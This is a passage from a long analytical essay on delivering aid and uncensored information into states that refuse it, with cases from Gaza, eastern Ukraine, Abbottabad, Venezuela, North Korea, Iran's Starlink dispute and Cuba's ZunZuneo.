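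The foundation delivered more food than the air drops, the ships and the pier combined. If three meals weigh half a kilogram, its 187 million meals weighed about 31,000 tonnes. That is around 15 truckloads a day for some two million people over the four and a half months to the ceasefire. The foundation closed in November 2025.

The foundation's sites were the deadliest of these aid routes for the people they were supposed to help. By early September 2025, OCHA had reported more than 2,100 Palestinians killed while seeking food. That total includes people killed along the routes of UN and other convoys, as the Court's opinion correctly says in one passage, though a later passage places all the deaths at or near the foundation's sites. The UN human rights office counted 1,373 deaths up to 31 July, 859 near the sites and 514 on the convoy routes, and attributed most of the killings to the Israeli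 army. Israel called them "exceptional and unfortunate incidents" and said its soldiers could fire near aid sites only in response to a clear and immediate threat to life.

Supporters of the foundation could say that the UN's convoys were also deadly and lost most of their food, but both systems were operating after Israel's 11-week blockade had left people desperate.

### The flotillas and the law of blockade

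Activists have tried since 2008 to reach Gaza by sea without asking Israel's permission. A few small boats got through that year. Israel declared a naval blockade in January 2009, and its navy has stopped the flotillas since, including more than 40 boats in October 2025. The boats carried only token amounts of aid, and their organisers openly aimed to challenge the blockade as well as feed people.

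The worst confrontation came on 31 May 2010, when Israeli commandos boarded six ships in international waters. Passengers on the largest, the Turkish *Mavi Marmara*, fought them with clubs and iron bars. The commandos killed nine people, and a tenth died later of his wounds.

Two UN inquiries disagreed about whether the blockade was legal. In 2010 a fact-finding mission for the Human Rights Council treated the blockade as part of Israel's wider closure of Gaza, which it considered collective punishment of civilians. It concluded that the blockade was unlawful and that Israel had no right to stop the ships. In 2011 a panel appointed by the Secretary-General and chaired by Geoffrey Palmer, a former prime minister of New Zealand, considered the naval blockade separately from the restrictions on land. The panel found it a legitimate way to keep weapons out, partly because Gaza had no port that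 could handle large cargo ships, so blocking the sea did little to deprive civilians. But it found the force used in the raid excessive and unreasonable. The panel had no power to summon witnesses and worked mainly from Israel's and Turkey's own inquiries.

The panel's reasoning depended on goods reaching Gaza by land, so it gives little support to the blockade from March to May 2025, when Israel had also closed the land crossings. The *San Remo Manual*, a non-binding statement of naval law from 1994, forbids a blockade that harms civilians excessively compared with its military benefit. If civilians lack food, the blockading state must let food through, but it may search the cargo and decide how it travels. Israel could therefore lawfully have sent a flotilla's food to its port at Ashdod for inspection if it then let the food into Gaza. The activists had a good argument that Israel had to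 admit the aid, but a weaker one that it had to let their boats land.

### The position in late 2026

Much more food has entered Gaza under the ceasefire. COGAT reported that 1.78 million tons of food entered between October 2025 and 7 June 2026, about three times what the World Food Programme considered necessary, and that food prices fell by 72 percent between September 2025 and May 2026. *Israel provided Gaza with triple the food it needed during ceasefire* (Eichner, 2026) adds that the total includes private shipments, though COGAT says relief food alone was also enough.

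The tonnage is hard to reconcile with the counts Haaretz obtained, which show about 19,600 trucks from March to May 2026. Even if every truck carried 20 tons of food, they would have held less than 400,000 tons in total, so at least 1.3 million tons would have had to arrive in the remaining five months or so. That is possible, but it would mean food deliveries fell sharply in the spring.

The most serious shortages are now of shelter and fuel. Nearly 295,000 households need help with shelter for the winter, and 26 health facilities were about to run out of fuel at the start of December, according to OCHA. The Israeli army said in November that it had let in more than 8,200 trucks of winter supplies (Swan, 2026, *8,200 trucks of winter supplies allowed into Gaza, IDF says*).

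Both Israel's restrictions and a lack of money limit aid. Relief deliveries fell by 35 percent between October and November 2026, and OCHA reports that agencies also had less cargo ready to send because they were short of funds. Even if all the expected winter supplies got in, agencies would still lack $144 million, about half of what they need for shelter. The restrictions also make the money run out faster. Winter supplies cost more than eight times as much in Gaza as abroad, according to Norwegian Refugee Council figures in OCHA's *Humanitarian Situation Report* (2026) of 26 November, so an agency that can't import tents can buy only a few locally.

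International charities also face new registration rules. In August 2025, 27 governments and other partners warned that these rules could force essential organisations to leave, according to the Greek Foreign Ministry's *Joint statement on the humanitarian situation in Gaza (12.08.2025)* (2025). That December Israel told 37 organisations, including MSF, that their licences were ending. Registration determines whether the government will recommend visas and work permits for a charity's foreign staff, according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court urges international aid groups to withdraw registration petitions*. At a hearing in July 2026 the judges pressed the charities to drop their challenge to the rules. JNS's *Israeli High Court urges aid groups to drop challenge to NGO registration* (2026) reports that one judge said people who call Israel an apartheid state have no right to enter it.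 A state may decide whom to admit to its own territory, but the test under Article 59 is whether an organisation distributes aid impartially, and its opinion of Israel doesn't determine that.

Aid work also remains dangerous. On 27 November 2026 an Israeli drone killed two unarmed watchmen at an MSF clinic in Gaza City. OCHA counts at least 602 aid workers killed since October 2023, 15 of them since the ceasefire.

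On 12 November 2026, 53 countries and organisations appealed to Israel's incoming government to allow rapid and unimpeded aid through every available crossing. Britain, Qatar and Jordan led the appeal, according to Jiji Press's *53 Countries, Organizations Urge Next Israeli Govt to Allow Gaza Aid* (2026). The signatories asked Israel to admit more dual-use goods for shelter, water and health care, and to let patients travel to hospitals in the West Bank. They also said Israel still had not let in the amount of aid promised in the peace plan that the Security Council endorsed in resolution 2803 of November 2025, according to Palestine News Network's *53 countries and organizations urge Israel to allow unhindered humanitarian aid* (2026).

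The signatories did not propose a way to deliver aid without Israel's agreement, and there was probably no workable one to propose. The Security Council could bypass the Syrian government at Bab al-Hawa because no Syrian government soldiers were there. Israeli soldiers hold the crossings into Gaza and could stop trucks even if the Council had authorised them, and the United States would probably veto such a resolution anyway.

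## Aid used as a cover for other aims

Governments that keep aid out often say that it hides things such as weapons, spies or a plan to overthrow them, and sometimes they are right. In 2014 Russia sent what it called relief into a part of Ukraine where its own soldiers were fighting. In 2011 the CIA had a doctor run a vaccination campaign to help it find Osama bin Laden. In 2019 the United States tried to send real food and medicine into Venezuela, but American officials also wanted the aid to weaken the president.

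### Russia's convoys into eastern Ukraine

Pro-Russian separatists seized much of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions in the spring of 2014, and the Ukrainian army fought to take them back. By August thousands of people there lacked water, electricity and medical care. On 11 August President Vladimir Putin said Russia was sending an aid convoy, although Western governments had warned him not to use relief as a pretext for invasion (The Moscow Times, 2014).

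Ukraine's president, Petro Poroshenko, accepted an international mission led by the Red Cross, with Russia taking part, as long as no Russian soldiers escorted it, according to RFE/RL's *Ukraine* (2014). The ICRC wanted agreement and security guarantees from every party. On 12 August, with 280 Russian trucks due at the border that night, the ICRC still needed to know exactly how big the convoy was and what it carried, according to its *Ukraine* (2014). The convoy then waited for about a week because Ukraine feared a "Trojan horse" carrying military supplies to the separatists, according to The Moscow Times' *Red Cross Paves Way for Russian Aid Convoy to Enter Ukraine* (2014).

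Under the agreed procedure, Ukrainian and Russian border guards and customs officers checked the trucks together at a crossing on the Russian side, while the ICRC supervised. They began on the evening of 20 August and had checked 37 vehicles by the following night. Late the next morning, Russia started sending the convoy into Ukraine without waiting for the rest to be checked. By 15:55, 227 vehicles had gone through, 190 of them uninspected, according to OSCE's *Spot report UPDATE* (2014). The OSCE, a European security organisation to which both countries belong, had observers at the crossing.

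No ICRC staff travelled with the trucks. TASS's *Red Cross says its representatives not escorting Russian aid convoy in Ukraine* cites a spokeswoman who said that Luhansk had been heavily shelled overnight and that the organisation needed both sides to confirm its safety. Its absence therefore did not imply a judgment about the cargo, but it left the convoy without a neutral observer on the road.

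The Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Ukraine accused Russia of smuggling and said Russian forces had blocked its inspectors. The White House said that Russia had no right to send any cargo into Ukraine without Ukraine's express permission, and that the vehicles were military and had Russian drivers.

The OSCE observers could confirm only part of this. They saw no Ukrainian officers in the crossing area that morning, though some were filming the trucks from their camp next to it. That fits Ukraine's account but does not establish who kept the officers away. The observers had no mandate to check cargo, as OSCE (2014) explained in its first report of the day, and they had lost their internet connection at the site. They could count the vehicles that left, but they could not see the border, which lay beyond the control area, or say what the vehicles carried or where they went.

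In November 2022 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had controlled all the separatist areas since 11 May 2014. According to the court's summary, *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (European Court of Human Rights, 2023), Russian soldiers were active there from April 2014, and a large deployment had begun by August at the latest. Russia also gave the separatists weapons "on a significant scale" and helped to finance them. In its final judgment of 9 July 2025, *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), the Grand Chamber held Russia responsible for the separatists' acts as well as those of its own forces.

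These findings show that Ukraine had good reason to distrust Russia, but they do not by themselves show that the trucks carried weapons. *Russia's convoy to East Ukraine*, a commentary from the European think tank ECFR, argues that Moscow could smuggle arms in less visible ways and that the convoy was more useful as publicity and as a distraction from that smuggling. This seems the likelier explanation. The convoy let Russia, which was supplying the war, present itself as the rescuer of people whom Ukraine was shelling.

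Russia's one fair complaint was about delay. On 21 August the ICRC said that the Ukrainian authorities had delayed the aid, according to Kyiv Post's *World Bulletin* (2014). Once the joint checks began, they covered roughly 30 vehicles a day, far fewer than the UN's hubs for Syria could handle. At that rate, the remaining 190 would have taken about six more days. But slow inspection was a reason to bring in more inspectors and scanners, and people in Luhansk could have had the first 37 loads in the meantime.

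A second Russian convoy crossed in September 2014, and dozens more followed over the next few years without Ukraine's consent. OSCE observers counted them at the crossing until September 2021, when their mission closed because Russia would not extend it.

### The vaccination campaign in Abbottabad

In 2010 the CIA began to suspect that bin Laden was living in a walled compound in the Pakistani city of Abbottabad. It wanted proof before sending soldiers into an allied country. One option was to collect DNA from children in the compound and compare it with that of bin Laden's sister, who had died in Boston. The agency recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, who hired local health workers without telling them the purpose, and Pakistan's health authorities did not know about the operation.

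The team started giving hepatitis B vaccine in a poor part of the city in March 2011. A few weeks later it moved to Bilal Town, the wealthy suburb where the compound stood. According to The Guardian, which exposed the operation that July, the team left when the children in the first neighbourhood were due their second dose. A nurse reportedly got into the compound, but it is unclear whether she obtained any DNA. American forces killed bin Laden in May 2011. A Pakistani court later sentenced Afridi to 33 years in prison.

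The Pakistani Taliban had long claimed that polio vaccination was a plot to sterilise Muslims. In a religious ruling in June 2012, they cited Afridi's case, a real but different plot, as evidence that "polio agents could also be spies".

*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) measured how vaccination changed, using a government household survey covering 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012 in districts that held 97 percent of Pakistan's population. The study counted a child as vaccinated only if the interviewer saw the dose recorded on a vaccination card.

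The two economists compared children born before and after the news broke. Vaccination might have changed over that time for other reasons, so they also compared districts. Parents were more likely to hear and believe the Taliban's message where Islamist parties were popular, so the economists used those parties' share of the vote in 2008 as a measure of exposure. If the vaccination rate fell by 1 percentage point in a district with little Islamist support and by 7 points in one with a lot, they would attribute the 6-point difference to the news and the propaganda that followed.

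The table shows how much further vaccination fell for each standard deviation of Islamist support, a statistical unit for how widely districts differed.

| First dose of | Children with the dose on a card | Extra fall, percentage points | Extra fall as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polio vaccine | 42.0% | 5.8 | 14% |
| Diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine | 45.3% | 5.4 | 12% |
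| Measles vaccine | 27.8% | 5.4 | 19% |

The gap between districts near the top and bottom of the range of Islamist support was 23 to 39 percent. For the first two vaccines, the fall was about 3 percentage points larger among girls, who were a particular focus of the sterilisation rumour. Parents in strongly Islamist districts also became less likely to take sick children to a trained doctor. The number of vaccination drives changed similarly across districts, so the main cause was probably parents refusing vaccines rather than vaccinators no longer coming.

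This is good evidence of harm, but the method cannot detect a fall that was the same everywhere, so it gives no national total. It also cannot fully separate the effect of the CIA's operation from the effect of the Taliban's propaganda about it. Mainstream media had covered the operation widely, but the falls were largest where many people got their news elsewhere. The propaganda therefore probably caused much of the harm, although the CIA's operation had made it easier to believe.

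Vaccination cards may also undercount the children who were vaccinated. Only 3.6 percent of parents said their child had not had the polio vaccine, yet fewer than half had a card showing it. Some parents probably gave the answer they thought the interviewer wanted, but many children may have received drops that were never recorded. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann found no sign that parents in Islamist districts had become less likely to keep cards, which makes the fall in vaccination rates more credible than the low average rates.

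The effect also faded among children born after mid-2012. By then vaccinators were carrying religious rulings in favour of vaccines and working with local clerics.

### Attacks on vaccinators, polio and the American pledge

Gunmen began a campaign against vaccinators in July 2012. That December they killed several in Karachi, including a teenage girl, and the authorities temporarily stopped the polio drive, according to Newswise's *White House Responds to Public Health Deans*. By early 2015, attackers had killed about 70 health workers. The CIA (2014) told a reporter that militants had been attacking aid workers in Pakistan for years before the bin Laden raid. That is true, so the agency cannot be blamed for all of the killings, but it chose as its cover people who were already in danger.

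The link with polio is plausible but harder to measure. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann estimate that each standard deviation increase in Islamist support led to 0.83 more cases per district per year, compared with an average of 0.89. They had data for only four years and treated all of 2011 as after the news, although it broke in July.

Pakistan's recorded polio cases fell from 198 in 2011 to 58 in 2012, then rose to 306 in 2014. Most of the 2014 cases were in the tribal areas along the Afghan border, which the study leaves out. Militant commanders there had banned vaccination in 2012 in protest at American drone strikes. The Abbottabad operation was therefore one of several causes of the outbreak, and probably not the largest.

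In January 2013 the deans of twelve American schools of public health asked President Barack Obama to rule out using vaccination programmes as cover for intelligence operations. They noted that President John F. Kennedy had made a similar promise to the Peace Corps, the American volunteer programme. The White House replied on 16 May 2014 that the CIA would make "no operational use of vaccination programs" or their workers, and would not seek or exploit genetic material obtained through the programmes. The policy applies worldwide.

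The CIA's director had adopted this policy in August 2013, but the deans did not receive their answer until nine months later. While the policy was secret, it could not reassure parents in Karachi. The pledge covers only vaccination, not food distribution or other medical work, and a later director could change it.

### The aid stopped at Venezuela's border

A state can sometimes obtain consent for its aid by recognising a government that will give it. In January 2019, after Venezuela's economy had collapsed and millions of people had left to escape shortages of food and medicine, the United States recognised Juan Guaidó, the head of the National Assembly, as interim president in place of Nicolás Maduro. Guaidó wanted American aid, so in Washington's view the host government had consented. But Maduro still controlled the army and the border, and his government kept Venezuela's seat at the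 UN.

On 23 February trucks carrying American supplies tried to cross into Venezuela from the Colombian city of Cúcuta. Goodman (2021) recalled in *Watchdog* that the attempt was "billed as the beginning of the end" for Maduro. Maduro closed the border, and his security forces violently stopped the trucks. People were hurt, and about $34,000 worth of supplies was destroyed. American officials blamed Maduro's forces for burning the trucks, but a New York Times reconstruction from video suggested that a protester's petrol bomb had probably started the fire by accident.

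The most damaging account of the operation came from the US government's own auditors. *Enhanced Processes and Implementer Requirements Are Needed To Address Challenges and Fraud* (USAID Office of Inspector General, 2021) reported that the government had treated relief as "a key tool to elevate support to the Venezuela Interim Government". The head of USAID, rather than its relief specialists, ordered goods to be stockpiled at the border, after appeals from Guaidó's side and foreign policy guidance from the White House and State Department.

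Politics affected what USAID bought for Venezuela, how it moved the goods and whom it paid. The shipments included a nutritional supplement that the agency's specialists had already judged unnecessary for Venezuelan children. Military planes carried about 115 tonnes to the border, at up to two and a half times the cost of commercial transport. USAID also kept funding for UN agencies low because Guaidó's side thought the UN supported Maduro, even though some of those agencies already had the means to deliver inside Venezuela.

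USAID spent about $2 million buying and moving 368 tonnes of supplies for Venezuela. By August 2019 only 8 tonnes, about 2 percent, had arrived there. The rest went to people in Colombia or was sent to Somalia. The inspector general's main conclusion was that the aid was not aligned with humanitarian principles (Reuters, *U.S. aid to Venezuela was not aligned with humanitarian principles, audit finds*, 2021).

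This was a mixed case because the need was real, much of the cargo was useful, and Maduro's refusal may well have been arbitrary. But the Americans had designed the delivery so that he would lose whether he let in his rival's trucks or stopped them in front of the cameras. In April 2019 his government let the Red Cross bring in medical supplies and generators, so it would accept at least some relief from a sender that was not trying to replace it.

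### Five checks for a pretext

Relief workers already follow practices that make it hard to use aid as a cover for other aims. They declare their cargo, let a neutral body inspect it, distribute it according to need alone, travel without soldiers and allow outsiders to report on the results. The International Court of Justice also required distribution according to need alone in the Nicaragua case.

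| Check | Russia's first convoy, 2014 | Abbottabad, 2011 | Venezuela, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open cargo | Failed for 190 of 227 vehicles | Passed, as far as anyone knows: the vaccine seems to have been genuine | Passed: journalists could see the goods in Cúcuta |
| Neutral inspection | Failed: Russia left before it was finished | Failed: health authorities did not know about the campaign | Failed: no neutral body took charge of the delivery |
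| Impartial distribution | Unproven: no neutral witness followed the trucks | Failed: the team chose Bilal Town because of the compound | Failed: politics influenced the choice of goods and partners |
| No military escort | Disputed: the United States called the trucks military vehicles | Passed | Partly failed: military planes flew in some of the goods |
| Independent reporting | Mostly failed: observers could only count vehicles | Failed: the operation was secret | Passed: reporters were present and an inspector later published an audit |

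Counting passes and failures would be a poor way to use this list, because a cover operation can pass some of the checks. A customs officer who opened Afridi's boxes would have found only vaccine. The team was deceptive about its purpose, and the clues were in its conduct. It worked without the health authorities' knowledge and left one neighbourhood before the children had their second dose. Impartial distribution is the hardest check to fake, because an operation with another aim will sooner or later have to put that aim ahead of people's needs. It is also the slowest check to apply, because the evidence appears only after the aid has arrived.

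Cargo checks are quicker and work well against smuggling. Breaking off an agreed inspection, as Russia did, is a particularly bad sign, because an honest sender has little to gain from it unless people will die during the delay. Even then, the sender can send the trucks that have already passed inspection.

### When suspicion becomes an excuse

Any government that wants to keep relief out can cite these cases. In 2012 Pakistan ordered the foreign staff of Save the Children to leave, after investigators linked the charity to Afridi. The charity denied any part in the operation. The CIA had made the accusation plausible, whether or not Pakistani officials believed it, and families who relied on the charity suffered some of the consequences.

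If a government says it fears that aid trucks are carrying weapons, a neutral search of the trucks is a good answer. If it refuses the search, weapons are probably not its real concern. But a government can also use inspection to stall, so both sides should agree beforehand how many trucks the inspectors will check each day, and each truck should leave as soon as it is cleared.

Inspection is much less effective against spies. Sending local staff doesn't solve the problem either, since Afridi and his nurses were Pakistani. It helps more if relief workers operate through an established programme that the health authorities know about, and if foreign governments publicly promise not to use such programmes for spying. A government may still fear that foreigners will see things it wants to hide, such as a massacre or a famine. That fear is often realistic, but it is not a valid reason to refuse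 food.

When a host government objects to the sender's politics, the solution is to have someone else deliver the aid. In August 2014, Ukraine did not trust Russia to deliver aid in its own trucks, but it agreed that the Red Cross could bring in the cargo.

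## Sending information into closed states

Sending news, films and internet access into a closed state avoids some of the problems of unauthorised aid. It can be done without trucks, staff or open roads, and officials cannot decide which districts receive it. The people it reaches can usually ignore it. But governments jam the signals and punish the people who receive them, and the punishment may be severe.

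Most of the material sent into closed states, such as South Korean dramas, is not relief in the legal sense because people do not need it to survive. A storm warning or news of a safe road might qualify. The ban on arbitrarily refusing relief therefore mostly does not apply to this material.

### Short-wave radio

Short-wave signals bounce between the upper atmosphere and the ground, so a station can reach listeners thousands of kilometres away. They need only a battery-powered radio, which transmits nothing that police could trace.

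A government can block a broadcast by transmitting noise on the same frequency. This works better in cities, because covering a whole country would take a great many transmitters. Governments still raise short-wave interference at the ITU, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies. The agenda of a November 2025 ITU meeting lists British complaints about interference with Britain's stations and a reply from China. North Korea also fixes the dials of legal radios to state stations. People alter their sets or buy smuggled ones, but a neighbour who overhears a foreign broadcast can report them, and the punishment can be years of forced labour.

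### Memory sticks and leaflets for North Korea

Activists in South Korea use balloons to send leaflets, dollar bills and memory sticks into North Korea. Others put memory sticks in bottles of rice and float them north by sea, and smugglers carry sticks across the border from China. A memory stick can hold dozens of films and is easy to hide or lend.

North Korean phones cannot open files that lack an official digital signature, and some take screenshots that the owner cannot delete. Inspectors also search homes. A December 2020 law set a penalty of five to fifteen years' forced labour for watching or keeping South Korean films, and the death penalty for distributing them in quantity. The UN human rights office, which had interviewed more than 300 people who left the country, reported in September 2025 that the government had executed people for distributing foreign TV series.

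A leaflet is harder to refuse than a broadcast, because it may land in the field of someone who never wanted it. Carelessness by the senders can also endanger other people. Kim (2026), in *Nonprofit fined after defector data found in balloon launched toward North Korea*, reported that South Korea's privacy regulator had fined a charity 7 million won (about $5,400) after an employee launched a balloon carrying the personal data of 131 people who had left the North. Many of those who leave still have relatives there, whom the North Korean government could punish.

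### South Korea's leaflet laws

The balloons also affect South Koreans who live near the border. North Korean soldiers shot at some of the balloons in 2014, and in 2020 the North blew up a joint liaison office after complaining about leaflets. That December, South Korea's parliament banned the launches, with penalties of up to three years in prison or a fine of about $22,000, according to Voice of America, a broadcaster funded by the US government.

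On 26 September 2023 the Constitutional Court struck down the ban by seven votes to two. The majority accepted that protecting lives was "an important public interest", according to Radio Free Asia's *S Korean court rules anti-Pyongyang leaflets ban 'unconstitutional'*. But they found the ban covered too much expression and punished it too harshly, as Asia Business Daily's *Unconstitutional 'Anti-North Korea Leaflet Law'... Constitutional Court* reported. The majority thought the police could instead stop individual launches that endangered people. The two dissenters argued that the ban limited only one way for activists to express their views.

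After South Korea's top court overturned the country's leaflet ban, North Korea threatened a "fire shower", according to Daum News' *North threatens 'fire shower' after South's top court overturns leaflet ban*. In 2024 the North sent thousands of balloons full of rubbish to the South.

South Korea's parliament passed two laws in December 2025. One bans all unmanned free balloons from no-fly zones, according to AFP's *Seoul passes law to ban sending balloons to North Korea* (2025). The other lets police block launches near the border, as The Korea Times' *Nat'l Assembly passes bill allowing police to intervene in anti-NK leaflet launches* (2025) reported. The opposition People Power Party called the police law a revival of the ban that the judges had struck down, according to Asia Business Daily.

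That criticism is only partly fair. If officers use the police law only when a launch is dangerous, it resembles the milder alternative the majority had suggested. The aviation law applies to every balloon, whatever it carries, so it is easier to defend as a safety rule. But no-fly zones cover much of the border, so the two laws together could stop nearly as many launches as the old ban did.

### Censorship tools and satellite internet

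A virtual private network, or VPN, encrypts a user's traffic and sends it through a server abroad. The censor can see a connection to the server but not which sites the user visits. Censors look for patterns typical of VPN traffic and block the servers, and developers respond by disguising the traffic and changing servers. In China an ordinary user who is caught usually faces a warning or a modest fine, but courts have sent some VPN sellers to prison.

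A VPN is useless if the government cuts the country's connection altogether, as Iran did on 8 January 2026 during nationwide protests. Starlink, the satellite internet service owned by the American company SpaceX, was one of the few ways left to get online. A user needs a small dish with a clear view of the sky. The dish exchanges signals with passing satellites, which relay the traffic to ground stations outside Iran.

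Starlink users in Iran reported serious disruption in January. Iran's top internet official later said that the government had caused it and called it the government's first successful operation against the terminals, according to InternetUA's *Іран заявив про виведення з ладу терміналів Starlink під час протестів* (2026). Terminals use GPS to find their position, so jamming GPS can slow or break the connection.

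Iran has never allowed anyone to import Starlink terminals, according to Naharnet's *Iran calls seized Starlink devices 'spoils of war'* (2026). Kanchwala reports in *Iran Calls Starlink A 'Tool Of War'* that people who use or own one risk six months to two years in prison, and those who import or distribute them risk up to five. The death penalty is possible if the authorities link the offence to spying or national security.

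Iranian police said they had seized 997 Starlink terminals and detained 163 people in four months, according to TRT Haber's *İran polisi*. In November 2026 the intelligence ministry announced nine arrests and the seizure of 70 more devices in Kordestan province, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran dismantles terrorist cells in Kordestan, seizes 70 Starlink devices* (2026). The American group Holistic Resilience had estimated in January that Iran contained more than 50,000 terminals. If that is roughly right, police found about 2 percent of them in those four months, so a household's risk of being caught may be fairly low, though the penalty is severe.

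The US government smuggled thousands of Starlink terminals into Iran, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran calls seized Starlink gear 'lawful spoils'* (2026). In November 2026 The Washington Post reported that Iranian forces had used Starlink in attacks on American troops, a claim SpaceX called "patently false". Iran's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied it, and said that whoever had confiscated the equipment could decide how to use it. Even if the report is wrong, terminals sent to civilians can be diverted, as food and fuel can.

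### The right to information and the rules on signals

Article 19 of the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds, regardless of frontiers". A government may restrict this freedom only by law, and only where necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. Iran and North Korea are parties to the covenant, while China and Cuba have signed but not ratified it.

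The test is similar to the one for an arbitrary refusal of relief. A government might be justified in blocking a channel that directs bomb attacks, but it would struggle to show that it had to cut off 90 million people or imprison someone for watching a drama. However, the Covenant sets out duties that each government owes to the people under its authority, and does not give foreign states a right to send the information.

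Other rules give the receiving state more say. In December 1982 the UN General Assembly adopted principles on television broadcast directly from satellites to homes abroad, by 107 votes to 13 with 13 abstentions. The principles mention the right to information, but also call on the broadcasting state to notify and consult the receiving state, and to start the service only on the basis of agreements or arrangements. Most of the votes against came from Western states, which saw these conditions as a veto over foreign news. The principles are not binding and cover only television. They are mainly useful today as evidence of how many governments wanted the power to refuse such broadcasts.

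The radio regulations, which are binding, depend more on where the equipment is.

| Medium | Equipment in the receiving country | That state's permission |
|---|---|---|
| Short-wave radio | A receiver only | Not required for the broadcast |
| Satellite television | A receiver only | An agreement or arrangement, under the non-binding 1982 principles |
| Satellite internet | A terminal that also transmits | A licence, under the radio regulations |

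A Starlink dish sends signals as well as receiving them, so a dish in Iran legally counts as a radio station there. Iran calls its argument against the dishes "spectrum sovereignty", and Tech Policy Press' *global fight over who governs communications satellites heats up* concedes that "they had a point". International radio regulations can also work against Iran. In 2010 the ITU's Radio Regulations Board, which rules on disputes about interference, urged Iran to stop interference with a European satellite that carried foreign broadcasts in Persian.

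### The rulings on Starlink in Iran

Iran's complaint about Starlink first came before the same board in March 2023. That October the board asked the United States and Norway, the countries responsible for Starlink's registrations, to act immediately to disable the terminals in Iran, according to de Selding in *International regulators ask US, Norway to 'immediately disable' Starlink service in Iran*.

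The two governments replied that Iran had not produced evidence of specific terminals. Norway added that, according to the operator, it was not practicable to check every terminal in the world. ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services* records that the board rejected both arguments. The board considered that Iran could not be expected to find every small, portable dish in a large and mountainous country. In November 2025 it also noted that Starlink had recently located and disabled more than 2,500 terminals operating illegally in another area, so it could evidently do the same in Iran.

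In March 2026 the board found that Norway was not complying with its obligations, but concluded that it had no authority to suspend Starlink's frequencies as a penalty. According to the ITU, the board had received no reply from either government by its next meeting that summer, so it repeated both the request and this conclusion. The board will report on the problem to a world radio conference in 2027. Iran summoned Norway's ambassador in October 2026 to protest against Norway's inaction, according to Xinhua's *Iran summons Norwegian envoy over Oslo's inaction on Starlink's "unauthorized" operations* (2026).

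The United States argues that the board is exceeding its mandate. The board's reading of the radio rules seems better, since a licence requirement would mean little if an operator could ignore it wherever police failed to find the dishes. But its published reasons do not consider whether Iran is violating Article 19. ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) reports that on 13 January 2026, five days into the shutdown, Iran's ambassador in Geneva publicised a letter asking the ITU to act and claiming that "terrorist groups" had used the terminals to coordinate sabotage. If SpaceX had obeyed, it would have closed one of the last channels open to everyone else.

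Iran's refusal may well be unlawful, but as with relief convoys, that would not make the service lawful. Iran cannot easily stop the signal at the border as it could a convoy, so in practice a private company decides whether Iranians stay connected.

### What people do with uncensored information

Access to uncensored information may change very little by itself. In an experiment with about 1,800 university students in Beijing, reported in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave a random group 18 months of free access to a tool for bypassing censorship. Nearly half of the group never activated it, and almost none of those who did spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

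Chen and Yang also encouraged some students to read those sites for four months, partly by paying them for correct answers to quizzes about the articles. These students kept reading foreign news after the payments stopped. They learned more about censored events, trusted the government less and became more pessimistic about China's economy. The main obstacle was therefore that students lacked interest, partly because they did not know what the sites offered.

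Random assignment makes this strong evidence about these students, but they were privileged young people in calm times. Demand can rise quickly in a crisis. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts, in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), found that when China blocked Instagram during the 2014 Hong Kong protests, many users got VPNs, which also led them to banned sites such as Twitter.

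Foreign media can also make life under a dictatorship easier to bear. Most of East Germany could receive West German television, but the area around Dresden lay in a valley too far from the transmitters. *Opium for the Masses* (2009), by the political scientists Holger Lutz Kern and Jens Hainmueller, compares East Germans with and without access to it, using a confidential survey by an East German research institute from 1988–89.

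Kern and Hainmueller found that West German television made its viewers more content with life in East Germany and with its government. They think viewers mainly wanted entertainment, which offered an escape. In areas with good reception, a smaller share of people applied to leave the country. To estimate the effect on viewers, the study compared regions where different shares of people watched. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 percent of people watched in one region and 30 percent in the other, and that satisfaction with the government was 6 percentage points higher in the first. If the regions were otherwise alike, the extra 60 percent of people who watched must account for the whole gap, so watching raised satisfaction among them by 10 points. The study used a more careful version of this method.

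The result depends on Dresden being similar to other regions in every other important way, which nobody can fully check. It also describes attitudes shortly before the government fell, not what people did afterwards. But a later study by Charles Crabtree, David Darmofal and Kern (2015) found no sign that West German television had increased protest in 1989.

The evidence on North Korea comes mostly from people who left. *A Quiet Opening* (2012), by Nat Kretchun and Jane Kim, reports on a 2010 survey of 250 North Korean refugees and travellers. Nearly half had watched a foreign DVD while in the country, and about a quarter had listened to foreign radio. South Korea's unification ministry interviewed 6,351 people who had left and reported in 2024 that more than 80 percent of those who escaped between 2016 and 2020 had watched foreign videos.

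These surveys show that the material gets through, but they probably overstate its reach. Most refugees come from provinces near China, where smuggled goods are easiest to find. People who enjoy foreign films may also be more likely to leave, so the surveys cannot show that the films persuaded anyone to go. They do show that many people wanted this material enough to risk being sent to a labour camp.

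### ZunZuneo, the secret messaging service for Cubans

In April 2014 the Associated Press revealed that USAID had secretly created ZunZuneo, a messaging service for Cubans. It started in 2010 and used text messages because few Cubans had internet access. Contractors obtained about half a million Cuban phone numbers and hid the service's origin behind foreign companies. According to one memo, there would be "absolutely no mention of United States government involvement".

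The ZunZuneo service attracted at least 40,000 users with football, music and weather news. The plan was to introduce political messages later, which might help Cubans organise protests. The contractors also recorded how receptive users seemed to political content. ZunZuneo closed in 2012 when its funding ended. USAID said the programme had been discreet, not covert, and that it aimed to let Cubans speak freely to one another.

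ZunZuneo gave Cubans a useful service, but they could not properly choose whether to accept it because they did not know that a hostile government was paying for it and collecting their data. If the Cuban authorities had discovered the sponsor first, users could have come under suspicion for a connection they knew nothing about. ZunZuneo would have failed the openness checks that expose a false aid convoy. It also gave other governments a real example to cite when they call foreign internet projects subversive, as Iran does with Starlink.

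### American broadcasters in late 2026

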